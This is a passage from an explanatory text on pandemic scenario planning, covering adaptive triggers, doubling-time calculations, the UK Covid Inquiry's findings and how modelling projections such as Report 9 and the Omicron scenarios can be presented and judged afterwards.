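| R above 2.1, contacts cut by less than 15% | 68 | 68 | 34% | 100% |

The second description is better than the first on both measures. The third includes no futures where the plan works, but it misses two thirds of the failures. None of them mentions nurses, because sick leave makes little difference here. The plan fails in about 18 per cent of futures if every nurse is at work and about 23 per cent if a fifth are off sick.

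Analysts usually use an algorithm for the search. The most common one, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), starts with a box that contains every future and repeatedly peels off the thin slice whose removal raises the density most. Coverage falls as the box shrinks, and the analyst decides where to stop. An alternative, CART, divides the whole range of futures into separate regions. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), CART often scores better on coverage and density but frequently produces too many regions to interpret.

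A description can score well and still be too complicated to use. In an example from EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, PRIM searches 882 runs for 89 cases of interest. The first box it finds contains 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100 per cent. But its coverage is only 51 per cent, and it takes six conditions to describe. A councillor could not easily remember six conditions and watch for them. The algorithm may also find a pattern that exists only in the sample, so the analyst should check the description against a new set of futures.

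A short description of what a policy's success depends on can change a debate. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a law that backed terrorism insurance. RAND varied 17 factors and found that two mattered most for whether the law would save taxpayers money: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much a future Congress would pay to uninsured owners. Two government agencies had concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption would have reversed the agencies' conclusion. Congress renewed the law.

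The council's plan fails when the infection spreads quickly and people don't reduce their contacts much on their own. It could add beds, but it could also order people to reduce their contacts if they haven't already done so. To do that in time, it needs to decide in advance when to give the order.

### Testing 78 rules for reopening California

The RAND study of California tested rules of this kind. The higher a rule's level of caution, the fewer infections it took to trigger restrictions. At the baseline caution level of 6, the strictest restrictions began when one person in 1,200 was infected. At a level of 24, they began at one in 4,800.

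The epidemic model divided Californians into five groups by age, health and whether they did essential work in person. People mixed at home, at work, at school, in shops, during leisure and elsewhere, and each level of restrictions changed how much they mixed in each place. For example, closing schools reduced contacts at school but increased them at home. A separate economic model estimated the income lost each week.

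Nascimento de Lima and colleagues ran every rule in the same 20,000 futures and calculated regret separately for deaths and for days under restrictions. They compared the rules by each rule's 75th-percentile regret, the level its regret stays below in three quarters of the futures.

| Rule | Regret in deaths per 100,000 people | Regret in days under restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Caution always 24 | 0 | 252 |
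| Caution always 12 | 4 | 247 |
| Caution always 6 (baseline) | 12 | 238 |
| Caution always 3 | 28 | 209 |
| Caution always 0.5 | 93 | 73 |
| 12, halved on 26 September 2021 | 5 | 238 |
| 24, cut to a tenth on 4 July 2021 | 9 | 213 |
| 6, halved on 10 March 2021 | 24 | 211 |

Among the constant rules, fewer deaths always meant more days under restrictions. But the rule that started at 24 and dropped sharply in July did better than the baseline on both measures. Other rules that started strict and relaxed later also dominated the baseline. Rules that changed over time dominated every constant rule except the strictest and the most relaxed.

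Nascimento de Lima and colleagues explain this by the order in which people got vaccinated. The most vulnerable went first, so the average infection became less deadly over time. Under a fixed threshold, one infected person in 1,200 counts as equally dangerous in January, when few old people are protected, and in September, when most are, so the threshold is too loose at first and too strict later. This reasoning would not apply without a vaccine.

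Relaxing the threshold doesn't help if it was too loose to begin with. The last rule in the table starts at the baseline and relaxes in March, which doubles the regret in deaths and saves only 27 days.

These results have three limitations. In deciding which rules dominated others, the study counted a day of mild restrictions the same as a day of staying at home, so a rule that starts strictly may have fewer days under restrictions but harsher ones. It also compared percentiles for deaths and days separately, so a rule that dominates another by this standard may still do worse in many individual futures. And people in the model didn't become more careful when infections rose unless the state told them to, though the team acknowledges that such reactions might be the main influence on the results. The comparison is good evidence that a fixed threshold can lead to unnecessary deaths and days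 under restrictions, but weaker evidence for any particular date or level of caution.

California had already moved in this direction before the study appeared in October 2021. It imposed regional stay-at-home orders in the winter and linked its thresholds to vaccination in March 2021. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues complain that governments often changed their reopening plans without rigorous analysis.

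### Signposts and pathways

Besides its first actions, an adaptive plan includes signposts, which officials will monitor; triggers, which are the signpost values that set off a change; and the actions officials have agreed to take at each trigger. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combined these with a way of mapping the order in which a government might take its actions.

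Planners first define success, such as no floods and at most one water shortage every ten years. They then test each action across many scenarios to find its tipping point, the conditions in which it no longer meets that standard. The date when this happens is the action's "sell-by date", which differs between scenarios. Planners need only a rough date, such as about 50 years from now, with a range of 40 to 60. When an action reaches its sell-by date, the government has to switch to another. Each possible sequence of actions is a pathway.

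Haasnoot and colleagues draw the pathways like a metro map, with stations where the government can change lines. In their example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and the government can choose from four actions. A and D would work for the next 100 years in every scenario. B would last only about five years, so the government would soon have to change again. C would work for 100 years in all but one scenario, so the government would need a signpost to show whether that scenario was developing.

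The map also helps planners notice when one action rules out another. Haasnoot and colleagues applied the method to the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that protects the surrounding land from floods and stores fresh water. They estimated that the current policy would work for about 30 years, and that modest improvements would add about ten more. After that, the Dutch could let the lake rise with the sea or install huge pumps to keep it at its present level. If they chose the pumps, they could no longer store extra fresh water by raising the lake.

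This was an illustration with many simplifications. Haasnoot and colleagues concluded only that the approach was worth testing further. They cite an earlier argument that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. A single plan that turns out well may have succeeded by luck, and governments rarely follow two competing plans side by side.

### Working out when to act

A trigger has to come well before the tipping point, because an action takes time to work. Suppose a city has 1,000 hospital beds, admissions and occupied beds double every five days, and new restrictions take 14 days to stop the growth. Demand grows about sevenfold in those 14 days (2^(14/5)), so the city must act by the time patients occupy about 144 beds. If it waits until half the beds are full, it will have about 3,500 patients by the time the restrictions work.

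In general, if a city has *K* beds, demand doubles every *d* days and a measure takes *L* days to work, the trigger is *K* divided by 2 to the power *L/d*. With 1,000 beds, the triggers are:

| Doubling time | Measure takes 7 days | 14 days | 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 198 beds | 39 beds | 8 beds |
| 5 days | 379 beds | 144 beds | 54 beds |
| 7 days | 500 beds | 250 beds | 125 beds |

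The council can apply this to its flexible plan. It has 600 staffed beds and needs two weeks to open the exhibition hall. If patient numbers double every five days, it should start opening the hall at 86 patients. It already has 100, so it should start today. With the hall open, it will have 2,600 beds, so it should order strict restrictions at about 373 patients, which it would reach in nine or ten days. If the restrictions stop the growth within two weeks, the council avoids the future with 6,400 patients. If numbers double every three days, however, the trigger for restrictions is about 102 patients, so the council has almost no time left to order them.

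The British government had to make a similar calculation in March 2020. On 18 March, England's chief medical officer sent the prime minister a paper that is now in the records of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). London had 800 intensive-care beds, and COVID-19 patients occupied just over 100. The paper assumed that the number of these patients was doubling every five to six days and calculated that the beds would be full in 15 days. It also stated that SAGE, the government's scientific advisers, would understand the effect of the existing measures better in two to three weeks. By then, London would have had few or no beds left.

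SAGE's estimate of the doubling time was also wrong. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that before strong restrictions, confirmed cases in European countries doubled every three days on average (range 2.2 to 4.3). In Italy, hospital and intensive care admissions doubled every two to three days. They presented the three-day figure for Britain to a government modelling committee on 20 March 2020. Another team had independently reached the same figure, and SAGE quickly revised its estimate.

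Pellis and colleagues also found that restrictions typically took at least nine days to affect confirmed cases. If cases double every three days, they grow eightfold in nine days, and London's intensive-care patients would increase at the same rate, from 100 to 800. On these figures, London had already reached its trigger on the day of the paper. The true trigger was probably earlier still, because patients reach intensive care some time after they test positive. A city can't easily solve this problem by adding hospital capacity, since doubling it would provide only three more days.

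A planner who doesn't know the doubling time should compare the two possible mistakes. If the city with 1,000 beds sets its trigger at 39 patients and numbers double every five days, it imposes restrictions about nine days earlier than necessary. If it sets the trigger at 144 and numbers double every three days, it has nearly 3,700 patients for 1,000 beds. The first mistake usually does much less harm, so it makes sense to base the first trigger on the shorter plausible doubling time and revise it as data come in.

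The city can also gain time by measuring something that changes earlier than hospital admissions. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* compares simulated epidemics in which officials adjust restrictions using either hospital tests, which have a 14-day delay, or rapid public testing, which has a two-day delay. With rapid testing, total cases were 80 per cent lower and restrictions were 6.7 per cent less strict on average. Officials with the faster data also reacted more strongly to each change in the numbers, so the improvement didn't come from the data alone. Strong reactions are only safe when the data are recent, because officials could otherwise tighten or relax restrictions at the wrong time.

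### One plan for all scenarios, or one for each

A planner can choose a single course of action that works in every scenario, or prepare a different one for each and switch between them. *A Scenario-based Model Predictive Control Scheme for Pandemic Response through Non-pharmaceutical Interventions* (Herceg, Dell'Oro and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a simulated epidemic. A computer chose how strict restrictions should be, up to a maximum that cut transmission by 75 per cent, and could change them every 14 days. It had to keep the number of hospital patients below 0.2 per cent of the population while restricting people as little as possible. The penalty for restrictions was the square of their strictness, so very strict measures counted disproportionately.

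The model had six uncertain inputs, including the rates of transmission, recovery and death. Each could take its usual value or be 5 per cent higher or lower, which gave 729 scenarios (3^6). In what Herceg and colleagues call the "robust" approach, the computer chose one sequence of restrictions for all 729. In the "recourse" approach, it chose a separate sequence for each scenario, but all the sequences had to begin with the same step, since officials don't know at the start which scenario they are in. In both approaches, the computer applied the first step, then planned again from the new state of the epidemic.

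Both approaches kept hospitals below the limit in all the scenarios. The recourse approach began with much milder restrictions and was slightly milder on average, because it allowed for tightening later if things went badly. It also kept a smaller safety margin. A third controller, which planned with only the usual values of the inputs, reached a point in some of the bad scenarios where no permitted restrictions could keep hospitals below the limit.

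The result supports planning for several scenarios, even if the planner expects to adapt. It doesn't show that a government could safely start as mildly as the recourse approach did. That approach assumes officials will know which scenario they are in after the first step, but Pellis and colleagues' evidence suggests that officials may need more than a week to see whether a measure has worked. The scenarios were also similar, since changing the inputs by 5 per cent moves the model's reproduction number (R) only between about 2.1 and 2.6. Herceg and colleagues also assume that the probability of each scenario is known. A council that can't tell whether R is 1.2 or 2 should keep a larger safety margin.

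### A known worst case and no trigger

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the UK's four governments wasted February 2020 even though they knew that up to 80 per cent of the population could be infected. They also came to realise that their test-and-trace system was too small. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* adds that the Cabinet did not meet during the half-term break and that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chaired no meetings of the emergency committee COBR.

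Infections that double every five days grow 56-fold in 29 days, the length of that February. The governments had a description of the disaster, but they hadn't agreed what would trigger them to expand testing, draft restrictions or call ministers together. Heather Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, thinks they should have moved faster once scientists knew that the virus had spread beyond China and was making far more people seriously ill there than official figures showed. Either fact could have been a trigger. The governments also hadn't planned for a lockdown, so even with a good trigger they would have had no prepared response.

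Ministers announced restrictions on 16 March and a lockdown on 23 March. Hallett reports an estimate, from a model by a team at Imperial College London, that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). They are right that nobody can observe what would have happened, but delay leads to more deaths while infections are growing exponentially, whatever the exact number. Hallett thinks that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary, so people may also have lost more freedom because ministers acted late.

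The governments repeated the mistake when they had much better data. According to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, the Inquiry found that none of them paid enough attention to a possible second wave and that there was "little contingency planning in place". England did not impose a short lockdown in September or early October 2020 and had to impose a longer one on 5 November. Scotland responded quickly and strictly to local outbreaks and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. In 2021, officials repeatedly named a variant that could evade immunity as the greatest strategic risk but had no detailed plan for one when Omicron arrived.

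### False alarms

An early trigger will sometimes set off unnecessary restrictions. A laboratory may report a backlog of tests all at once, or an outbreak in one care home may look like the start of a wave. Suppose the council acts whenever cases rise by a certain amount in a week, and any quiet week has a 10 per cent chance of such a rise. Over half a year of quiet weeks, the council has a 94 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If it waits for two such rises in a row, the chance falls to about 21 per cent. But in a real wave, the council would then act a week later, and if patient numbers double every five days, it would have 2.6 times as many patients by that time.

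The council can decide how many false alarms to accept by comparing costs. When it compared Wait with Staged, and only the mild and severe futures were possible, Staged was the better choice if the severe future had more than a 12 per cent chance. A trigger for Staged would therefore be worthwhile even if only one alarm in eight were real. For Hard, at least two alarms in three would have to be real. The council could reasonably use an early, unreliable trigger for cheap measures, such as checking the data, calling in reserve nurses and starting to open the hall, and require stronger evidence before closing schools.

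This calculation counts the harm from each false alarm separately, but people may stop obeying restrictions after several unnecessary ones. The council can limit the damage by telling residents in advance that some alarms will be false, and by lifting restrictions quickly when an alarm proves false.

The council also needs a trigger for lifting restrictions, set lower than the one for imposing them. If it closes bars at 144 patients and reopens them at 143, small changes in patient numbers will lead it to close and reopen them repeatedly. Pellis and colleagues warn that infections can build up unnoticed after restrictions end, while detected cases are still falling. The council should therefore wait long enough after each relaxation to see its effect before relaxing further.

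People can also manipulate a signpost. If a city's bars may open only when reported cases fall, a mayor who wants them open has a reason to test fewer people. California's plan made this harder by using two measures. A county could leave the strictest tier only if it had fewer than seven new cases a day per 100,000 people and fewer than 8 per cent of its tests were positive. If a county tested only its sickest residents, it would report fewer cases but a higher share of positive tests.

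### When politicians overrule the trigger

Ministers can ignore a trigger, and are most likely to want to when acting is unpopular. In late 2020 the four UK governments went ahead with plans to relax restrictions over Christmas while the more infectious Alpha variant spread, and changed course only when infections had reached critical levels. In Northern Ireland, where political disputes had damaged decision-making, ministers extended a short lockdown by a week, let it lapse for a week and then brought it back for two. Cases rose by 25 per cent during the gap, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, though it is impossible to tell from one week's figures how much of the rise the lapse caused.

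Sometimes ministers should overrule a trigger. The planners who set it may not have foreseen a new treatment, a milder variant or a fault in the data, and voters can hold ministers, but not a formula, responsible for a decision. Haasnoot and colleagues allow for this by including a full reassessment of the plan among the possible responses, for when its assumptions have clearly failed. California's fixed thresholds, for example, deserved to be changed as vaccination spread.

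It is difficult to allow this without letting ministers postpone every hard decision. A council could agree that the measure takes effect automatically two days after patient numbers reach the trigger, unless the mayor cancels it in public and explains which assumption has failed. It could also give each restriction an end date, so that the mayor has to justify extending it. These rules don't stop a determined mayor, but they prevent the council from delaying just because nobody called a meeting. If the mayor does cancel the measure, the council should recalculate the trigger that day, because if patient numbers double every five days, a two-week pause for discussion uses up the entire margin between 144 patients and 1,000.

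## Explaining scenarios to decision-makers and judging them afterwards

A mayor considering cancelling a restriction will probably look at a chart of what might happen next. If the mayor mistakes a scenario on the chart for a forecast, the city may act as though the worst case were expected. When the outcome is milder, people conclude that the modellers were wrong. Both mistakes happened repeatedly in Britain during the pandemic.

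Hallett (2025), in *Core decision-making and political governance*, finds that ministers failed to grasp the difference between a forecast, which answers a "what will" question, and a scenario, which answers a "what if" question. Chris Whitty told the Inquiry that nobody had presented the scenarios as predictions, but people often took them that way. Some ministers had trouble with more basic concepts. In July 2020 Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, noted that Boris Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Hallett wants governments to prepare a short course on such concepts for ministers, officials and press staff. The course would help, but ministers weren't the only people at fault.

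### Report 9 and the 510,000 deaths

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published the best-known scenario of the pandemic in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. They projected that if the epidemic ran unmitigated, 81 per cent of people in Great Britain would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die. The projection assumed that R started at 2.4, that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die, and that nobody would change their behaviour, with or without orders. They called this last assumption unlikely. A separate model from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) put deaths in an unmitigated epidemic at 250,000 to 470,000.

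| Policy in Report 9, with R at 2.4 | Deaths in Great Britain | Peak demand for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 510,000 | over 30 times capacity |
| Isolate cases, quarantine their households and keep over-70s apart | about 250,000 | at least 8 times capacity |
| Suppress the virus, switching strict measures on and off for two years | 8,700 to 98,000 | from a quarter of capacity to about twice capacity |

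Ministers could dismiss 510,000 deaths as unrealistic and still have a strong reason to change policy, because the best package short of suppression was projected to leave about 250,000 people dead and hospitals overwhelmed. The relative effectiveness of the policies barely changed when the team varied R between 2.0 and 2.6 and the fatality rate between 0.25 and 1 per cent. But the 250,000 figure had a similar weakness to the 510,000, because the team did not model people changing their behaviour without being told to, even though it thought this highly likely. If frightened people had stayed at home anyway, mitigation would have looked better.

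On 25 March, two days after the lockdown began, Neil Ferguson told MPs that British deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. Some commentators took this as a retraction. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, looked up the news report behind one such claim and found that Ferguson had been describing an epidemic under restrictions, with extra hospital capacity. His new figure was a forecast that could be checked against the outcome, and it proved too low when Britain passed 20,000 recorded deaths a month later. The 510,000 deaths in the do-nothing scenario can't be checked in the same way, because the country imposed restrictions.

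The suppression scenarios are just as hard to check, because the government did not follow the report's triggers and later variants spread faster than the virus the team had modelled. By March 2022, about 140,000 death certificates listed COVID-19 as the underlying cause, according to evidence in the Science and Technology Committee's *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks* (2022). All of the report's suppression scenarios had fewer deaths than this.

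### The chart of 31 October 2020

By October 2020, the government's worst case had proved too mild. City A.M.'s *Covid-19 now spreading faster than worst case scenario, Sage warns* quotes a SAGE document that put new infections in England at between 43,000 and 74,000 a day, whereas the reasonable worst case had allowed for 12,000 to 13,000. SAGE minutes released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) state that hospital admissions had also passed the planning level, and that deaths very probably would within two weeks.

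Between 9 and 19 October, four academic groups from SPI-M-O, the committee of modellers that advised SAGE, therefore did preliminary work for a new worst case. SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) lists their assumptions: R started between 1.3 and 1.5, winter raised transmission by about 10 per cent, infection gave permanent immunity, and the government added nothing to the measures in force in early October. That left out the local tier system, which began in mid-October. In the model from Public Health England and Cambridge University, deaths peaked at more than 4,000 a day. The other three groups' peaks were 2,700, 2,000 and 1,900, according to the news site Reaction.

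Vallance showed all four curves on television on 31 October, when Johnson announced England's second lockdown. The UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference* (2020) label them, in capital letters, as scenarios and "not predictions or forecasts". Hallett finds that the government nevertheless used the scenarios to help make its public case for the lockdown, and that newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers when deaths did not match the curves.

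The chart's highest curve was already wrong, so a better label would not have fixed it. The curve showed about 1,000 deaths a day by the end of October, roughly four times the true average, according to the BBC's *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown* (2020). The modellers had also produced a lower estimate by then, which the briefing did not use. A planner can fairly show a pessimistic scenario, but its starting values should at least match current data.

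MPs questioned Vallance and Whitty three days later (Science and Technology Committee, *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks*, 2020). Vallance called the top curve an outlier and said he regretted it if he had not made clear that these were scenarios. Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, pointed out that one slide showed deaths reaching two to four times the spring peak, while the next showed hospital admissions only about 25 per cent above it. Vallance explained that the second slide was a more reliable six-week projection, but viewers at home had little chance of working that out.

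Whitty told the MPs that much of his advice didn't depend on long-range modelling. England had 536 COVID-19 patients in hospital on 7 September, over 2,500 at the start of October and more than 10,000 by 3 November. The last two figures imply a doubling time of 16 or 17 days. Ferguson gave a doubling time of 17 days for admissions in the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown*, and said that R was still above 1 even with the tiers. The growth in hospital numbers, which anyone could check, was a much better argument for acting than the curve that reached 4,000.

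City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* reports that officials corrected the six-week projections after the briefing, cutting the upper figure for early December from 1,500 deaths a day to just under 1,000. These figures were a projection of current trends, so critics were right to count the correction against the people who made them.

The scenarios are harder to judge by what happened that winter. England locked down on 5 November, the Alpha variant spread, and deaths passed 1,000 a day in January. The modellers had assumed neither the lockdown nor the variant, so we can't tell whether they were right from either the lower toll in November or the higher one in January.

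Two days after the hearing, Humpherson (2020) wrote to Vallance on behalf of the statistics regulator. In the letter, *Transparency of data related to COVID-19*, he asked governments to publish a model's outputs, methods and key assumptions at the same time as they refer to it in public. At the hearing, Vallance could tell MPs only that the assumptions would be published very soon, and the MPs were due to vote on the lockdown the next day.

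### Omicron, and who chooses the scenarios

By early December 2021 the Omicron variant was spreading rapidly in Britain, and the government responded with "Plan B", a set of fairly light restrictions. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021) estimated that Omicron infections were doubling about every two days, and presented scenarios from two academic groups. These are the ranges if the government added nothing to Plan B:

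| Daily peak | Scenarios | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 600,000 to 2 million | 212,000 confirmed cases, which miss many infections |
| Hospital admissions | 3,000 to 10,000 | under 3,000 |
| Deaths | 600 to 6,000 | 273 |

Of the three British cases, this one counts most against the modellers, because their assumption about policy came true. Ministers did not go beyond Plan B in England, and deaths still peaked at less than half the bottom of the range, according to Simmons in *The Spectator*. The *SAGE 99 Minute* (2021) had stated that modelling indicated a peak of "at least 3,000" admissions a day, and a minimum is a prediction whatever the rest of the range is called.

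Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling committee, explained the miss to the Science and Technology Committee in March 2022. People cut their contacts about as much as they had in a lockdown, nobody knew how well the faster booster campaign would work, and each Omicron infection led to the next one sooner than modellers had assumed. The shorter interval matters because a doubling time doesn't determine R by itself. If infections double every two days, R is about 5.7 when each infection takes five days to cause the next, but only 2.8 when it takes three. In the simplest epidemic model, the wave peaks once 82 per cent of the people who can catch the virus have caught it at the higher R, and 65 per cent at the lower.

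Medley acknowledged that the best-case scenario should have been better than what happened, but was not. When told that Danish modellers had come closer to what happened because they allowed for voluntary changes in behaviour, he replied that his colleagues had looked at this but wanted data to base it on.

By then he was better known for a Twitter argument with Fraser Nelson, the editor of *The Spectator*, who asked him on 18 December 2021 why modellers published some scenarios and not others. Nelson gives his side in *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*. An LSHTM study had assumed that Omicron was as deadly as the Delta variant. Chivers (2021) reports that the study's scenario that seemed most likely projected between 40,000 and 50,000 deaths by the end of April. The bank JP Morgan reran the numbers with a milder virus and found that COVID-19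 patients would fill only a third as many beds at the end of January as at the peak a year earlier. Nelson wanted to know why ministers had not seen that scenario.

Medley answered, "We generally model what we are asked to model." He added that decision-makers are generally interested only in situations where they have to decide something. Nelson concluded that modellers were producing worst cases on request, without asking how plausible they were.

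Modellers had considered a milder virus, although Nelson thought nobody had. Medley told MPs that the work of 13 December included severity as low as 10 per cent of Delta's, and Vallance made the same point in a reply quoted by The Spectator. The magazine then objected to how the summary for ministers presented those runs. Modellers also could not simply assume that Omicron was mild. On 22 December, SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19* (2021) still called it extremely difficult to estimate Omicron's severity precisely, because so few older people had yet gone into hospital with it.

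SAGE was also highly confident that the speed of spread and the ability to evade immunity would affect admissions much more than severity would, according to minutes released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). While infections are doubling every two days, a virus a tenth as severe takes only about a week longer to fill the same number of beds. But growth eventually stops, and at the peak the milder virus causes a tenth as many admissions, so Nelson was right that the assumption deserved more attention.

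His strongest point was that leaving things alone is also a decision, and ministers can't judge it if the scenarios selected for them include only futures where it fails. In the council's comparison of Wait, Staged and Hard, for example, Hard does the most unnecessary harm in the mild future. If the advisers leave that future out because nothing needs deciding there, the largest regret for Hard drops from 55 to 27, and Hard looks almost as good as Staged, whose largest regret is 20.

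Medley told MPs that the worst thing for him would be ministers asking, "Why didn't you tell us it could be that bad?" That justifies including the worst case, but not leaving out the mild one. He also defended giving no probabilities, since nobody knew how the virus, ministers and the public would behave. Aaron Bell, one of the MPs, had objected that a government can take precautions against a 1 in 20 chance but not against every 1 in 10,000 chance. Even a rough statement of whether a scenario was closer to 1 in 20 or 1 in 10,000 would have helped.

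In *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, Freedman defends the December paper, arguing that its main purpose was to show how much difference restrictions would make and that nobody could read it in good faith as a confident prediction of disaster. He blames headlines such as "Scientists warn infections could hit 2 million a day", which presented the top of a range as a warning. He asks modellers to publish an explanation whenever the actual numbers differ from the modelled ones.

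### Judging a projection whose assumptions never came true

The most thorough evaluation of this kind, by Howerton and colleagues in 2023, covered nearly 1.8 million state and national projections from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which asked several teams for projections months ahead. They compared a projection with the outcome only where its scenario had stayed close to what happened, and only until an unexpected variant made the assumptions obsolete. In those periods, the hub's pooled projection was consistently more reliable than any single model, and its ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should have.

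Howerton and Lessler (2025) point out in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* that a projection can differ from the outcome for two reasons. The world may not have followed the scenario's assumptions ("scenario deviation"), or the model would have been wrong even if it had ("model miscalibration"). They argue that miscalibration matters more to decision-makers, because they choose a plan by looking at the scenarios the modellers ran.

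Suppose two models of the city each project the number of patients after 30 days if nobody changes their behaviour. People then cut their contacts by 25 per cent, and the city has 773 patients. Suppose also that R would otherwise have been 1.875. A real reviewer would never learn that number, but it lets us calculate that the city would have had 4,345 patients if people hadn't cut their contacts.

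| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| R in the model if nobody reacts | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Patients projected if nobody reacts | 6,400 | 753 |
| Difference from the 773 observed | 5,627 too many | 20 too few |
| Error after rerunning the model with the 25 per cent cut | 366 too many | 639 too few |
| Error in the scenario the council used | 2,055 too many | 3,592 too few |

Model A was the better guide, although it looks badly wrong. Model B looks almost perfect only because it underestimated the infection by about as much as people's caution reduced it. If people had carried on as normal, a council that trusted Model B would have been badly unprepared.

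Rerunning a model with what really happened removes the scenario deviation, but it measures only the error in the realised scenario. For Model A, that error was 366 patients, while the error in the scenario the council relied on was more than five times as large. No one can observe the second error directly, so Howerton and Lessler compare three ways to estimate it.

The simplest way to judge scenario projections afterwards is to check only those whose scenarios came close to reality, as the 2023 evaluation did. Someone has to decide how close is close enough, and the results apply only to those scenarios. Another way is to rerun each model for many places, such as the 50 American states, using each place's real conditions. The reviewer then looks at how the errors change with, say, the vaccination rate, and extends that pattern to estimate the error at the original scenario's rate. For this,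 modellers must rerun their models without using what they have learned since. Alternatively, the reviewer can use the differences between places to estimate what would have happened at the scenario's vaccination rate, and compare the projection with that estimate.

Howerton and Lessler tested all three methods on invented epidemics in 50 places, where they knew the true answers. Checking only the nearest scenario gave systematically biased results. Extending the pattern of errors reproduced the true spread of errors in 14 of 20 comparisons, and estimating the missing outcomes did so in 10 of 20. They still usually prefer to estimate the outcomes, partly because any mistake in the estimates then affects every model equally. The test used perfect data and models with roughly the right structure, so real evaluations will probably do worse.

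Both of the better methods need many places that experienced different conditions. Great Britain locked down everywhere at once, so a reviewer of Report 9 has no such places to compare within it and may never be able to say how wrong the projection of 510,000 deaths was.

The Inquiry met the same difficulty when it looked backwards. It estimated that a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, or 48 per cent of the total. This is a projection for a scenario that never happened, and critics called it speculative. Hallett's own chapter on modelling gives them some support. She warns there that models usually assume behaviour changes only when a government intervenes, whereas real behaviour changed a great deal and often unpredictably.

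A rough calculation shows that the figure depends on how fast infections were growing. If an earlier lockdown would have worked just as well, and first-wave deaths are proportional to the number of infections when it starts, then a 48 per cent cut in deaths implies that infections nearly doubled in the week before 23 March. If they grew by only 50 per cent that week, the cut would be 33 per cent, or about 16,000 deaths. If they trebled, it would be 67 per cent, or about 32,000. In all three cases the delay led to many deaths, but the number varies widely. People might also have been less willing to obey an earlier lockdown, before they had seen hospitals fill up.

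### Three questions for a reviewer

Someone reviewing a cautious plan after a mild outcome needs to ask whether the scenarios were plausible, whether the plan was robust across them, and whether the caution was worth the trade-offs. People often try to answer all three questions by pointing out that the worst case didn't happen.

A reviewer has to judge whether the futures were plausible by what people could have known when they wrote them. If planners prepare for ten unrelated worst cases, each with a 1 in 20 chance, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of them happens. So a worst case that doesn't happen is weak evidence that it was implausible, although a hundred in a row would be strong evidence. A better test is whether the assumptions already conflicted with the data. The top curve of October 2020 fails this test. The assumption that Omicron might be as severe as Delta mostly passes,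 since the evidence was still unclear a week later. A reviewer should also look for worst cases that were too mild, such as the one England exceeded in October 2020.

A single outcome shows how a plan performed in only one possible future. Ministers who declined to tighten restrictions in December 2021 got a good result, but Medley noted that the same variant caused a wave in the United States that was deadlier than that country's second wave. A reviewer would have to test Plan B against the other futures that ministers could have faced to find out whether it was robust or lucky. The plan may also be the reason the outcome was mild. If the council orders restrictions at 373 patients and the number never reaches 6,400, the empty beds don't prove that it overreacted.

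**Was the caution worth its cost?** In the council's table, Staged costs 15 more than Wait if the future is mild. The council accepted this extra cost for protection against a loss of 110 in the severe future. If the mild future arrives, the reviewer should ask whether 15 was a reasonable price given what the council knew, which requires a cost estimate made beforehand.

The British government had no such estimate. Hallett reports that the Treasury did not estimate how many jobs or how much economic activity would be lost with a lockdown, or without one. In September 2020 a Treasury briefing called a short lockdown "catastrophic" without analysing the economic effects of letting infections rise. Graham Stringer, one of the MPs who questioned Vallance and Whitty, complained that scientists had put numbers on the harm from the virus but not on the harm from lockdown. Whitty replied that many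 of the cancer and heart deaths blamed on lockdown were really due to the virus, since hospitals full of COVID-19 patients postpone other treatment. Both were good points, but nobody could settle the argument without the economic estimates missing from the Treasury's work.

### Rules for presenting a worst case

1. Put the assumptions in the same sentence as the number. A label elsewhere on the slide gets lost when a newspaper copies the figure.
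2. Show the result of each policy under the same assumptions, and include at least one plausible future in which the strictest policy proves unnecessary.
3. Draw the latest real data on the same chart, give the date of the modelling, and withdraw any curve that the data have already contradicted.
4. Keep scenarios and forecasts on separate charts, use the same measure on both, and explain why they differ.
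5. State roughly how likely the scenario is and how confident the modellers are. If they can't judge, say so and give the reason. Whitty thinks SAGE should have stated high or low confidence from the beginning.
6. Set out the expected costs of acting and of not acting, with their uncertainty, next to the deaths.
7. Publish the assumptions, methods and results before anyone votes on them.
8. Write down at the start which observations would show that the scenario no longer applies, and how someone will evaluate the model afterwards. Then publish the evaluation, including the errors that happened to cancel out.

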